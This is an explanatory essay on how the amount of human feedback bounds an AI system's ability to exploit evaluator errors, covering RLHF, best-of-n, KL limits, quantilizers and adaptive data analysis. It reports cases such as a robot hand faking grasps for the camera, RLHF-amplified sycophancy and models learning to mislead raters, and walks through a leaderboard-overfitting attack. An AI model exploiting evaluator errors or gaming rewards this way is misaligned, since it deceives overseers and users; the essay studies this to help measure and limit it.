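# How the number of feedback rounds limits the exploitation of human evaluators

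## What does it mean to exploit an evaluator, and what is being counted?

Developers tune many machine-learning systems and websites by showing them to people and keeping whatever gets the best response. An evaluator is anyone whose response counts, such as a paid rater comparing two chatbot answers or a shopper who clicks or doesn't. This mostly works because people tend to prefer better things, but they also make mistakes, and a system can gain as much approval from a mistake as from an improvement. Exploitation, whether or not anyone intends it, means raising the scores evaluators give by making their errors larger instead of making the output better.

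The standard example of exploiting an evaluator comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about training agents by asking a person which of two short video clips is better. A robot was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it moved its hand in front of an object without touching it, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

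Training could have produced this behavior without the robot intending to deceive anyone. Most likely, some of its movements happened to put the hand in the line of sight, people preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common.

### Three layers, two gaps

Three things can differ in this example: true quality (whether the hand holds the object), human judgement of quality (whether it looks that way to someone watching a video), and a prediction of that judgement. Developers use a prediction because people are too slow and expensive to score every movement. They fit a reward model to people's choices and use it to score the movements instead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinctions for chatbots: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with a few minutes to check it approves, and what score an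 automatic stand-in for that person would give it.

Evaluator error is the gap between true quality and human judgement, while reward-model error is the gap between human judgement and the reward model's prediction of it. The robot hand is an example of evaluator error, and DeepMind (2020) likewise used it to show how mistaken human feedback can lead to a faulty reward model.

Pong provides a clean case of reward-model error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, Christiano, Leike and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the volleys went on and on. The labels came from the real game score, so there was no evaluator error, and the agents failed because the reward model had captured only part of the goal.

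We can tell the two errors apart by imagining that a new person judges the finished behaviour. Anyone who knows Pong would object to the endless volley, and that feedback would correct the reward model. But a new person watching the robot hand through the same camera would approve it again. New feedback therefore corrects the model's mistakes about human judgement, but each new question is also another chance to encounter a mistake that people themselves make.

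Much of the best-known evidence covers only one of the gaps. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. This makes precise measurement practical, but it rules out evaluator error by construction. They name this as the main limitation of their work and give the robot hand as their example of what it leaves out.

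*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists process reward models, which typically score the steps of an answer, and language models acting as judges. These newer evaluators are in the same layer as the reward model and introduce their own errors.

### How the training and testing work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, goes like this:

1. The policy (the model in training) produces outputs, and people compare them in pairs.
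2. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, so that preferred outputs get higher scores.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to produce outputs that score well. Ideally, new outputs then go back to the people.

Step 2 needs a rule linking scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

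where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, the model predicts that people choose it about 73% of the time; at three points, about 95%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. In this way OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Meanwhile the robot piled up about 70 hours of simulated practice.

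Best-of-n doesn't use reinforcement learning. The policy generates, say, 16 answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A larger n means more optimisation pressure, because the selected answer comes from further out in the upper tail of the scores.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from where it started. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over all possible outputs, weighted by their new probabilities. If a model used to open its answers with a compliment half the time and now does so 90% of the time, the KL divergence for that choice alone is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training to keep the policy from moving too far.

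The standard formula for the KL divergence produced by best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 1.8 nats for 16 answers, about 6 for a thousand, and only about 10 for sixty thousand. These figures don't carry over to other methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so methods with equal KL don't necessarily apply equal optimization pressure.

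An A/B test is a randomised experiment on users. For example, a shop might show one checkout page to 10,000 visitors and another to 10,000 more. If the old page gets 500 sales and the new one gets 560, the shop keeps the new one. A/B tests usually involve no reward model, since the users' own behaviour is the score. The 60 extra sales are an improvement if they come from a clearer page and exploitation if they come from hiding the delivery fee until the last click, but the sales figures are the same in both cases.

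All of these can be subject to Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The usual example is answer length. Suppose that longer answers are better throughout the data that trained the reward model. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, whatever their length, so the policy keeps adding paragraphs. At some point the extra paragraphs stop helping, but the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues observed this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

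### Four things to count

It's tempting to talk about "how much feedback" a system has had as if that were one number. There are at least four:

- feedback rounds, meaning full cycles of showing outputs to people, collecting their responses and changing the system;
- human labels, meaning individual judgements or clicks;
- variants tried, meaning different outputs or designs that got a score, from a person or from a reward model;
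- training steps taken against a reward model between rounds, while no person is looking.

The Pong experiment shows how much the number of feedback rounds can differ from the number of timesteps. All the comparisons came in one batch of about 5,000 labels, so there was one feedback round. The agent then played for tens of millions of timesteps, with the reward model scoring its actions throughout.

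The number of variants can also grow without adding rounds. Gao and colleagues pushed best-of-n up to 60,000 answers per prompt with no new labels and no training steps, because best-of-n doesn't change the policy. Similarly, a website that tests twenty designs at once on a million users has completed one round. If it tests them one after another, choosing each in light of the last result, it has completed twenty rounds with the same number of variants and possibly the same number of users.

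New information about the human evaluators comes only from their labels. Training for ten million extra steps against a frozen reward model can further exploit what that model has already learned, including any human errors, but it can't reveal a human weakness that left no trace in the data. The training may still lead the policy to exploit such a weakness by chance, but it reliably finds the reward model's own mistakes.

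Feedback doesn't always come in distinct rounds. In the full method of Christiano and colleagues, labelling, reward-model fitting and policy training all run at the same time, so it makes more sense to count the labels collected after the policy started to change.

### Which errors can a system exploit?

Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Averaging the ratings of more people reduces this kind of error. Suppose that true quality and rater noise both follow bell curves with equal spread, and a developer selects outputs by one person's rating. On average, half of the apparent gain is real and half is luck. If the developer instead averages the ratings of nine independent raters, the variance of the noise drops to a ninth, and 90% of the apparent gain is real.

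Systematic error is error that people share. If nine viewers see the same misleading picture of the robot hand, adding more viewers won't correct the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that averaging works only if errors are independent and centred on a stable preference. If stressful working conditions bias most raters in the same direction, averaging won't remove that bias, even when no rater influences another. The paper proposes this as a hypothesis to test and does not show that it happens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists more familiar candidates for shared error, such as a preference for longer answers or for fluent but wrong ones.

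A shared error isn't automatically exploitable, either. If everyone rates everything five points too high, the ranking stays the same and there is nothing to gain. The error has to favour some outputs over others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn this into a formula for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Under weak optimisation pressure, the change in how often the model agrees is roughly

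$$\beta \, p(1-p) \, \Delta$$

Here β is the pressure, p is how often the model agreed at the start, and Δ is how much more reward an agreeing answer gets, on average, than a correcting one. With β = 1, p = 50% and Δ = 0.2, agreement rises to about 55%. If the model starts at 1%, agreement barely rises.

To test the idea, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it for each question containing one, then scored the answers with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, so the effect of the same selection pressure depends on which answers score higher. The experiment doesn't show whether these differences in reward came from the raters or from flaws in the reward models themselves. The proof that attributes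 them to raters assumes unlimited comparison data.

Real disagreement between raters fits neither category perfectly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at raters who gave inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Pure noise could flip a few verdicts where the majority was thin, but it shouldn't shift the averages that much, so these raters were also biased in some direction.

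Other errors are stable within one person but differ between people. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), specialists judged mental-health chatbots, and their agreement on one factor, boundaries, was 0.087 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ratings reflected the expert's own framework more than the response. Averaging over experts would smooth out these individual errors, but a system that deals with one expert at a time could learn them.

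### The hypothesis, and what could break it

The hypothesis is that a system can exploit evaluators only to the extent that it has learned about their errors. If it learns about these errors only by testing outputs on people, then few rounds, or uninformative ones, should mean little exploitation. Information theory sets an upper bound on this learning, since a choice between two clips carries at most one bit.

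Limiting evaluators to a small amount of feedback doesn't necessarily prevent exploitation. Nine hundred bits, or about 113 bytes, were enough to teach a backflip, and putting a robot hand in front of the camera is arguably a simpler behavior. OpenAI gave no label count for the robot hand, so we can't tell from that example how little feedback the exploit required.

There are also four ways for the hypothesis to fail outright.

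The system may have information about people before the first round. A language model, for example, has already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including flattery and salesmanship. Feedback then only has to select a trick the model can already perform, which takes far fewer bits than developing a new one.

Errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare outputs cause very large misjudgements. A blind search through enough variants could find one of these outputs without learning anything. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that, under strong pressure, a few answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction of a model's drift.

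The system may target individuals. A quirk that averages out across a thousand raters is still present in an individual user, and a system that retains information about that user between sessions gets its own series of feedback rounds with them.

Finally, evaluators change over time. They tire, drift in their standards or learn to spot a trick, and the white lines made the robot's evaluators better judges. Such changes make earlier knowledge of people's errors out of date, which helps the hypothesis. But people can also get worse at judging, and the system itself may be the cause. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators made more mistakes about a model's answers after the model was trained with RLHF than before.

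## How much can a given amount of feedback teach a system about human errors?

Statisticians have studied a similar problem. Suppose a researcher measures 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene whose activity correlates most strongly with weight loss. The reported correlation will usually be too high, because the gene ranked first partly by luck. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on the average size of this exaggeration. The less the noise in the data influenced the researcher's choice, the lower the limit. If we treat human errors as the noise, the same theorem limits how far a system can exploit its evaluators.

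### The Russo–Zou theorem

Say the researcher has $m$ estimates, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_m$, with true values $\mu_1$ to $\mu_m$, and picks number $T$ after looking at the data. Then

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T]\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}$$

The left side is the average exaggeration. On the right, $I(T;\phi)$ is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, which measures how much seeing the estimates helps you guess the choice. It is zero if the researcher picks a gene in advance, and it reaches its maximum of ln m nats if the estimates fully determine the choice and every gene was equally likely to be chosen.

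The theorem's main condition is that the noise in each estimate is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(\phi_i-\mu_i)}] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every real λ. Roughly, large errors must be at least as rare as they are under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any noise that stays within a fixed range meets this condition for some σ. The estimates can be correlated, and the researcher can use any selection rule, including intuition.

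The proof is short. Suppose the researcher picks estimate $i$. That news changes what we should believe about its noise, since winners tend to be lucky. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which its expected value rises on the news, and let $D_i$ be the KL divergence between its distribution after the news and before. A standard formula for KL divergence, combined with the sub-Gaussian condition, gives

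$$D_i \ge \lambda\Delta_i - \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

for any λ. The right side is largest at $\lambda = \Delta_i/\sigma^2$, and putting that in gives $\Delta_i^2 \le 2\sigma^2 D_i$. Now average over all the estimates the researcher might have picked, weighted by how often each one wins. The average of $D_i$ is at most $I(T;\phi)$, so the average of $\Delta_i^2$ is at most $2\sigma^2 I(T;\phi)$. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so taking the square root gives the theorem.

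If the estimates are pure bell-curve noise and the researcher always reports the largest, the limit is σ√(2 ln m), and the real exaggeration approaches it as m grows. In other cases the limit is far too high. Russo and Zou describe a researcher who uses one estimate as a random number to choose which of the others to report. The data completely determine the choice, so the mutual information is large, but if the estimates are independent there is no exaggeration.

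### From noisy data to mistaken people

Russo and Zou write about data analysis. Applying their theorem to human evaluators is an extension, and it isn't in their paper.

Let $e_i$ be the evaluator error for output $i$, counted as positive when people overrate it. We can use a probability distribution to describe the system's initial ignorance of these errors, even though they aren't random in the way a blood sample is. Before any feedback, each $e_i$ has expected value $\mu_i$, and $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty about it. After some feedback, the system chooses output $T$. By the theorem, $e_T$ exceeds $\mu_T$ on average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is now the mutual information between $T$ and the evaluator errors.

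We can put a number on I because the system learns about the errors only through labels. Processing data can't add information to it, whether the processing is a reward model or a month of reinforcement learning. So I can't exceed the information in the labels. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, or 0.693 nats, and k such labels give a limit of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \times 0.693\,k} \approx 1.18\,\sigma\sqrt{k}$$

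Four times as many labels therefore only double the limit.

The formula contains the number of labels but not the number of feedback rounds. Russo and Zou prove that the information from successive questions adds up, even when each question depends on earlier answers, so the ceiling for a thousand labels is the same whether they arrive in one batch or in a hundred rounds. The number of rounds can still greatly affect how close a system gets to the ceiling, because in one batch most labels go to outputs that the system will never use, while over many rounds the developer can label the outputs that currently rank highest.

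The limit applies only to error beyond what was predictable in advance. If a language model has learned from its training text that people overrate confident answers, that part of the error is in $\mu_T$, and exploiting it requires no labels. The limit also holds only on average, so a particular system can still find a serious human error by chance.

### How many bits does a label carry?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants of a chatbot and will release one of them. The choice contains at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information, so the evaluator error can rise by at most σ√(2 × 6.9), or about 3.7σ. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the developer picks the variant with the largest error, the actual increase is about 3.2σ.

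Since 6.9 nats is about ten bits, ten perfect yes-or-no answers could in principle identify the most overrated of 1,000 variants. But the questions would have to be like "is the most overrated variant among the first 500?", which no rater can answer. Finding the favourite among 1,000 variants through pairwise comparisons takes 999 comparisons, even if the raters are perfectly consistent. Nearly all the information in those comparisons is used to rule out variants that could not have won.

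Real labels also carry less than one bit. Suppose a rater's choice between two answers matches the typical judgement 70% of the time, with the mismatches occurring at random. The information that one such label carries about the typical judgement is at most

$$1 + 0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

so it takes at least eight of these labels to supply one bit. At 90% agreement a label carries up to 0.53 bits, and at 60% only 0.03. Even this overstates what a system learns about human errors, because the typical judgement also depends on quality. When someone prefers the answer that really is better, the label may contain hardly any information about that person's mistakes.

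Even with these corrections, the limit is too high to be useful for datasets of realistic size. Under a bell curve, an error of even 10σ essentially never happens, yet the limit is about 35σ for the 900 comparisons that taught OpenAI's simulated robot to do a backflip. For 33,000 labels, it is about 214σ at one full bit per label and about 74σ at 0.12 bits. Some datasets are larger still, such as the 100,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues generated for their experiments.

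The limit can also be higher than the largest possible increase in error. If evaluator error always lies between −1 and 1, it can't rise by more than 2, whatever the system does. In that case σ could be as high as 1, and after about three bits the formula would give a limit above 2, which is weaker than the one we already had.

Counting labels is useful when there are very few of them, or when they are used to choose among only a few variants. For a modern preference dataset, the count mostly shows that there was enough information to learn a great many human errors. It doesn't show whether training used the information that way.

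### Measuring how far the policy moved

A tighter limit comes from measuring what training did to the policy. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that if reward is sub-Gaussian across the starting model's outputs, then training can raise the average reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence of the new policy from the starting one. The maths behind this is the same as in the Russo–Zou proof, and it works for any quantity that we could in principle measure for each output. Evaluator error is such a quantity. If its spread across the starting model's outputs is σ and the tails are thin enough, then a policy that has moved 2 nats can't have raised the average error by more than 2σ.

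*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL formula for best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound, and Mroueh extended the proof to more realistic rewards. Earlier work, including that of Gao and colleagues, had treated the formula as exact. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time. Always giving the better one moves the policy by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and drawing more samples can't move it any further, even though the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is exact when rewards vary continuously and no two outputs tie.

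The table shows how far best-of-n can raise the quantity it selects for, by each method of calculation.

| Outputs sampled | Limit from counting variants | Limit from KL | Actual average for a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.35σ | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 1,000 | 3.72σ | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |
| 60,000 | 4.69σ | 4.47σ | 4.27σ |

The KL limit is closer to the truth in every row, but the bigger advantage is in reinforcement learning, where there is no natural number of variants to count. Take a model trained on 33,000 labels that ends up 10 nats from where it started. Its limit is about 4.5σ instead of 214σ. (σ now stands for the spread of errors across outputs, whereas before it stood for uncertainty about each error, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

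Policy movement has two further advantages over the label count. First, it grows when the policy trains for longer against a frozen reward model, which can increase exploitation without adding labels. Second, the KL limit holds regardless of what the system knew in advance. If a model learned about flattery from its training text, its policy still has to move for it to flatter more often than it did at the start.

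On the other hand, KL doesn't distinguish useful changes to the policy from harmful or irrelevant ones. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. They also found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement-learning steps. The limit then grows in proportion to the number of steps, and at 100 nats it is already 14σ.

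The same inequality also limits how much training can improve quality, since quality is something we could measure for each output too. If a developer keeps the KL at 0.02 nats, evaluator error can rise by no more than 0.2 of its standard deviation, and quality by no more than 0.2 of its own. Mroueh notes that no better algorithm can exceed this limit. Whether a given amount of movement was worthwhile therefore depends on how the gain divides between quality and error.

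### How a gain divides between quality and error

Gao and colleagues give the formula for the simplest case, known as regressional Goodhart, in which the score is quality plus independent error and both follow bell curves:

$$\text{gain in quality} = \text{gain in score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var(quality)}}{\mathrm{Var(quality)}+\mathrm{Var(error)}}$$

Suppose the quality of a chatbot's answers has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the evaluator error that raters share has a standard deviation of 1. The variances are 4 and 1, so quality accounts for 80% of any gain in score. Scores have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, and the best of 1,000 answers scores about 7.2 points above average. Of these, 5.8 points are quality and 1.4 are error. Error rises much less than the 3.7 points the information limit allows because the answer was selected for its high score, and high scores here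 come mostly from quality.

Now suppose the developer has fixed everything that was obviously wrong, so that the remaining variants differ in quality by only 0.5 points while people's errors are as large as before. The best of 1,000 now scores 3.6 points above average, of which 0.7 come from quality and 2.9 from error. Error makes up more of the gain because the variants differ less in quality, not because anyone has become more manipulative or gullible. If products tend to converge in quality like this, later feedback rounds will produce more exploitation per point gained than earlier ones, even with the same number of labels in each.

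In this simple model, selecting harder never lowers quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall as scores kept rising, and concluded that at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. It may be the assumption that errors are independent of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) constructs a case where errors are unbiased at every level of quality but vary more at some levels than at others. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. People judge outputs perfectly when quality is below −1 or above 1, but between those values their errors have a standard deviation of 2.

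In that case, fewer than one in three million outputs are good enough to score above 5 on quality alone. Middling outputs that score above 5 because of an error in their favor are more than 10,000 times as common. Selecting for higher and higher scores therefore ends up choosing almost entirely middling outputs. The information limit still holds, since it doesn't require independence, but the 80–20 division no longer applies.

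I think something like this is common with human judgement, because people can often recognise a terrible answer easily but struggle to tell a sound argument from one that only looks sound.

### When errors are heavy-tailed

Both limits hold only if extreme errors are as rare as under a bell curve. Suppose instead that an error larger than t has probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Errors above 10 then occur once in a thousand outputs, and errors above 100 once in a million. The standard deviation is only about 0.9, but the largest error among 1,000 outputs averages about 13.5. That is about 14 standard deviations above the mean, compared with the KL limit of 3.4 standard deviations for thin tails.

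This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL budget offers no protection in such cases, because for any score and any budget, however small, some policy within the budget reaches that score.

A policy can raise its average error substantially while barely changing, by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous error. With the 1/t³ distribution, errors above 10,000 have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand increases the average error by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02 nats. With a bell curve of the same spread, a divergence of 0.02 nats would allow an increase of less than 0.2. More extreme errors require even less divergence. Producing errors above a million once in every 100,000 outputs gives the same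 increase with about 0.0003 nats.

Meanwhile, the other 99.9% of outputs are no better or worse than before. The average score has risen sharply but average quality has not changed, provided that quality has thin tails. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". Their proof covers language models because a model writes one token at a time and the score depends only on the finished text, so some policy can produce any desired mix of texts.

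The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. To raise the probability of an output from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, a system has to come across that output or work out what it is. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence, which can allow real improvement. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL at a fixed value and then optimise hard. Once the score is high, they argue, the easiest way to raise it further is to make the rare hacks more severe and let quality fall.

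They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, and tests on random text gave thin-tailed or ambiguous results. A search for sequences with unusually high rewards found one that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using that sequence 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The catastrophic strategy was therefore very inefficient for these reward models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

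That experiment concerns the scores of reward models, and the tails of human error could look quite different. A rating from 1 to 7 can't be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But a bounded rating doesn't limit how bad the output can be. If medical advice earns 7 out of 7 and then kills the patient, the evaluator's error is far larger than the rating scale. Clipping the score doesn't remove this kind of tail, because the extreme value is the harm rather than the score.

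### Quantilizers

The heavy-tailed trick made one kind of output a billion times more likely. This barely increases KL divergence, which averages over all outputs, because such outputs remain rare. One possible response is to limit how much more likely each individual output can become.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of actions that we have reason to trust, such as the things a competent person might do. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best one. A developer could approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by sampling 1,000 answers from a trusted model, ranking them and choosing one of the top 100 at random.

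A quantilizer, which selects from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so it can multiply the expected value of any harm by at most 1/q. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or how heavy its tail is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, with at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, with at most 100 times. With a 0.1-quantilizer, an answer that the trusted model gives once in a trillion times comes up at most once in 100 billion.

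Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. An output can only win if it is among the n samples, so it is at most n times more likely to be chosen than in a single draw. Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer therefore both multiply expected harm by at most ten, but if scores follow a bell curve, the quantilizer gains 1.75σ on average and best-of-10 gains 1.54σ. Taylor proved that no method with the same cap achieves a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

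A quantilizer gives up the best outputs along with the fake ones. Best-of-1,000 would have gained 3.24σ. A smaller q recovers some of the lost gain, but the permitted harm grows much faster than the score. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 raises the average gain from 1.75σ to 2.67σ and the harm limit from 10 to 100.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, spells out what the guarantee needs. The true reward is the visible score plus a hidden part that the designer left out. The trusted behaviour must be adequate, in the sense that its hidden losses average no more than some small k. There must also be a ceiling c on how much better an action can be than its score. The hidden part then costs a quantilizer at most

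$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}$$

With k = 0.1, c = 0 and q = 0.1, the worst-case loss is 1. Raising c to 1 increases it to 10, because people's ordinary actions may have hidden benefits that offset their hidden harms, and the high-scoring tenth could contain all of the harms and none of the benefits. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee disappears for every strategy except plain imitation.

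Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a pinball game, players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely, which the designer didn't want. Systems that simply maximised the score gamed all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those systems in each. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, even though it was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball quantilizers were neural networks imitating the best of 380 recorded games, so they only approximated the method that the theorem covers.

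How well a quantilizer limits the exploitation of evaluators depends on how common exploits already are in the trusted distribution. A tenfold cap protects very well against an exploit that the starting model almost never produces, but it does little about a common one. If 5% of a model's answers flatter the user, and raters score those answers highest, a 0.1-quantilizer will flatter the user half the time without violating its guarantee.

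MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If the harms of separate decisions add up, the factor of ten still holds for the total. But if the harm comes from a particular combination of decisions, the factors multiply, so ten independent choices at q = 0.1 could make that combination ten billion times more likely.

The harm limit can compound across feedback rounds in the same way. Suppose a developer quantilizes at 0.1, trains the model to imitate the results, collects new feedback and starts again from the new model. The harm limit relative to the original model rises tenfold each round and reaches 100,000 after five rounds. If the developer instead always samples from the original model and uses new feedback only to rank its outputs, the limit for each output stays at ten regardless of the number of rounds.

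## Does it matter if the same people are tested again and again?

A developer who wants weekly feedback can recruit new raters each time or reuse the same ones. Reusing them is cheaper, but the developer then learns those raters' particular tastes as well as the tastes of people in general. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, which means choosing each new question about a dataset based on earlier answers from it.

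Here the dataset is a panel of n raters, and every new variant of the product is a question whose answer is the share of the panel that likes it. The developer wants to know the share of all users who would like the variant, and the two shares can differ because the panel is only a sample.

Suppose the developer designs 100 variants before testing any of them on 1,000 randomly chosen raters. Chance moves a typical score by about 1.6 percentage points. The least accurate of the 100 scores will be further off, but the standard bound, the starting point of *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), gives a 95% chance that all 100 are within 6.4 points of their true values.

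For k variants fixed in advance, the largest error grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}$$

If the developer chooses variants after seeing earlier scores, it can grow as

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

With k = 100 and n = 1,000, and ignoring constants, these come to 0.07 for fixed variants and 0.32 for adaptive ones. With 1,000 variants, the fixed figure rises only to 0.08, but the adaptive figure reaches 1, at which point the scores may be meaningless. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) expresses the same gap in terms of sample size. To keep the error at 0.1 for 100 variants, the developer needs about 460 raters if the variants are fixed and about 10,000 if they are adaptive.

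### How to please a panel and nobody else

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that produces the larger error. Their setting is Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants predict hidden labels, such as whether each of 1,000 photos is good or bad, and a public leaderboard shows how well they did. A contestant who knows nothing about photos can proceed like this:

1. Submit 100 lists of random guesses.
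2. Look at the scores. Each list is right about half the time, but some do slightly better by luck.
3. Discard the lists that scored below 50%.
4. For each photo, give the answer that most of the surviving lists gave.

The surviving lists are right on about 51.3% of the photos. A majority vote of 50 lists combines their small edges and cancels out many of their mistakes, so the final list is right on about 57% of the photos. Starting with 1,000 random lists raises this to about 71%. On any other photos, the final list is right half the time because its answers are still guesses.

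The same thing can happen with people. Imagine 100 trivial details of a chatbot, such as a greeting, a colour or a catchphrase, each of which pleases a random half of the population. The developer tests each detail on the same 1,000 raters and keeps the ones that more than half of them like. If people like the finished chatbot whenever they like most of its details, about 57% of the panel will like it, compared with 50% of everyone else. The developer needs only the panel's average for each detail, not individual ratings.

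In practice, the attack should work less well on people than on labels, because guesses about separate photos combine perfectly, while combining fifty catchphrases in one chatbot would probably annoy the whole panel.

Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 simulated labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. Under Kaggle's rules, the final list scored far better than chance on the leaderboard but got only about half of the other 8,000 labels right. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but this didn't prevent the attack from working. Their proof that the attack works covers any rounding finer than about 1/√n, where n is the number of leaderboard labels. For 4,000 labels, that is about 1.6 percentage points.

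Researchers can also do this by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) cites a simulation by the statistician David Freedman. He generated variables unrelated to the outcome, kept those that looked promising, and fitted a regression to them using the same data. The regression showed statistically significant relationships that didn't exist.

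The attack needs only two feedback rounds. The contestant can submit all the random lists at once and combine them afterwards, so only the last submission depends on earlier scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper by the same group, emphasises that a single adaptive step is enough to make the scores misleading. A developer who tests 100 variants in one batch and then builds a new one from the results shouldn't trust the same panel's opinion of the new one, even though this is only the second round.

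The number of rounds matters more if the developer uses new raters in each. Splitting 1,000 raters into two groups of 500, one for each round, reduces the error from 0.32 to about 0.10. With twenty rounds, each group has only 50 raters, and the error is back to about 0.30. Dwork and colleagues found a procedure with roughly the same guarantee, an error of √(r log k / n) for r rounds, that doesn't require knowing in advance where each round ends. It also uses up data only when adaptive choices cause overfitting, meaning a fit to chance features of the sample.

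### Telling the developer less

Other remedies keep the same panel but make its scores less informative, which also lowers the information limit from the previous section. The simplest is to add random noise to every score. The attack sorts lists that scored 51% from lists that scored 49%, and noise of several points makes that sorting little better than chance.

The theory behind this comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group so that changing one person's data hardly affects the results. If the scores barely depend on any one rater, the developer can't learn much about individual quirks. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2014 that this keeps adaptive testing reliable, and Bassily and colleagues improved the result. With suitable noise, the error for k adaptive variants and n raters grows roughly as k^(1/4)/√n, which gives 0.10 in the example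 of 100 variants and 1,000 raters.

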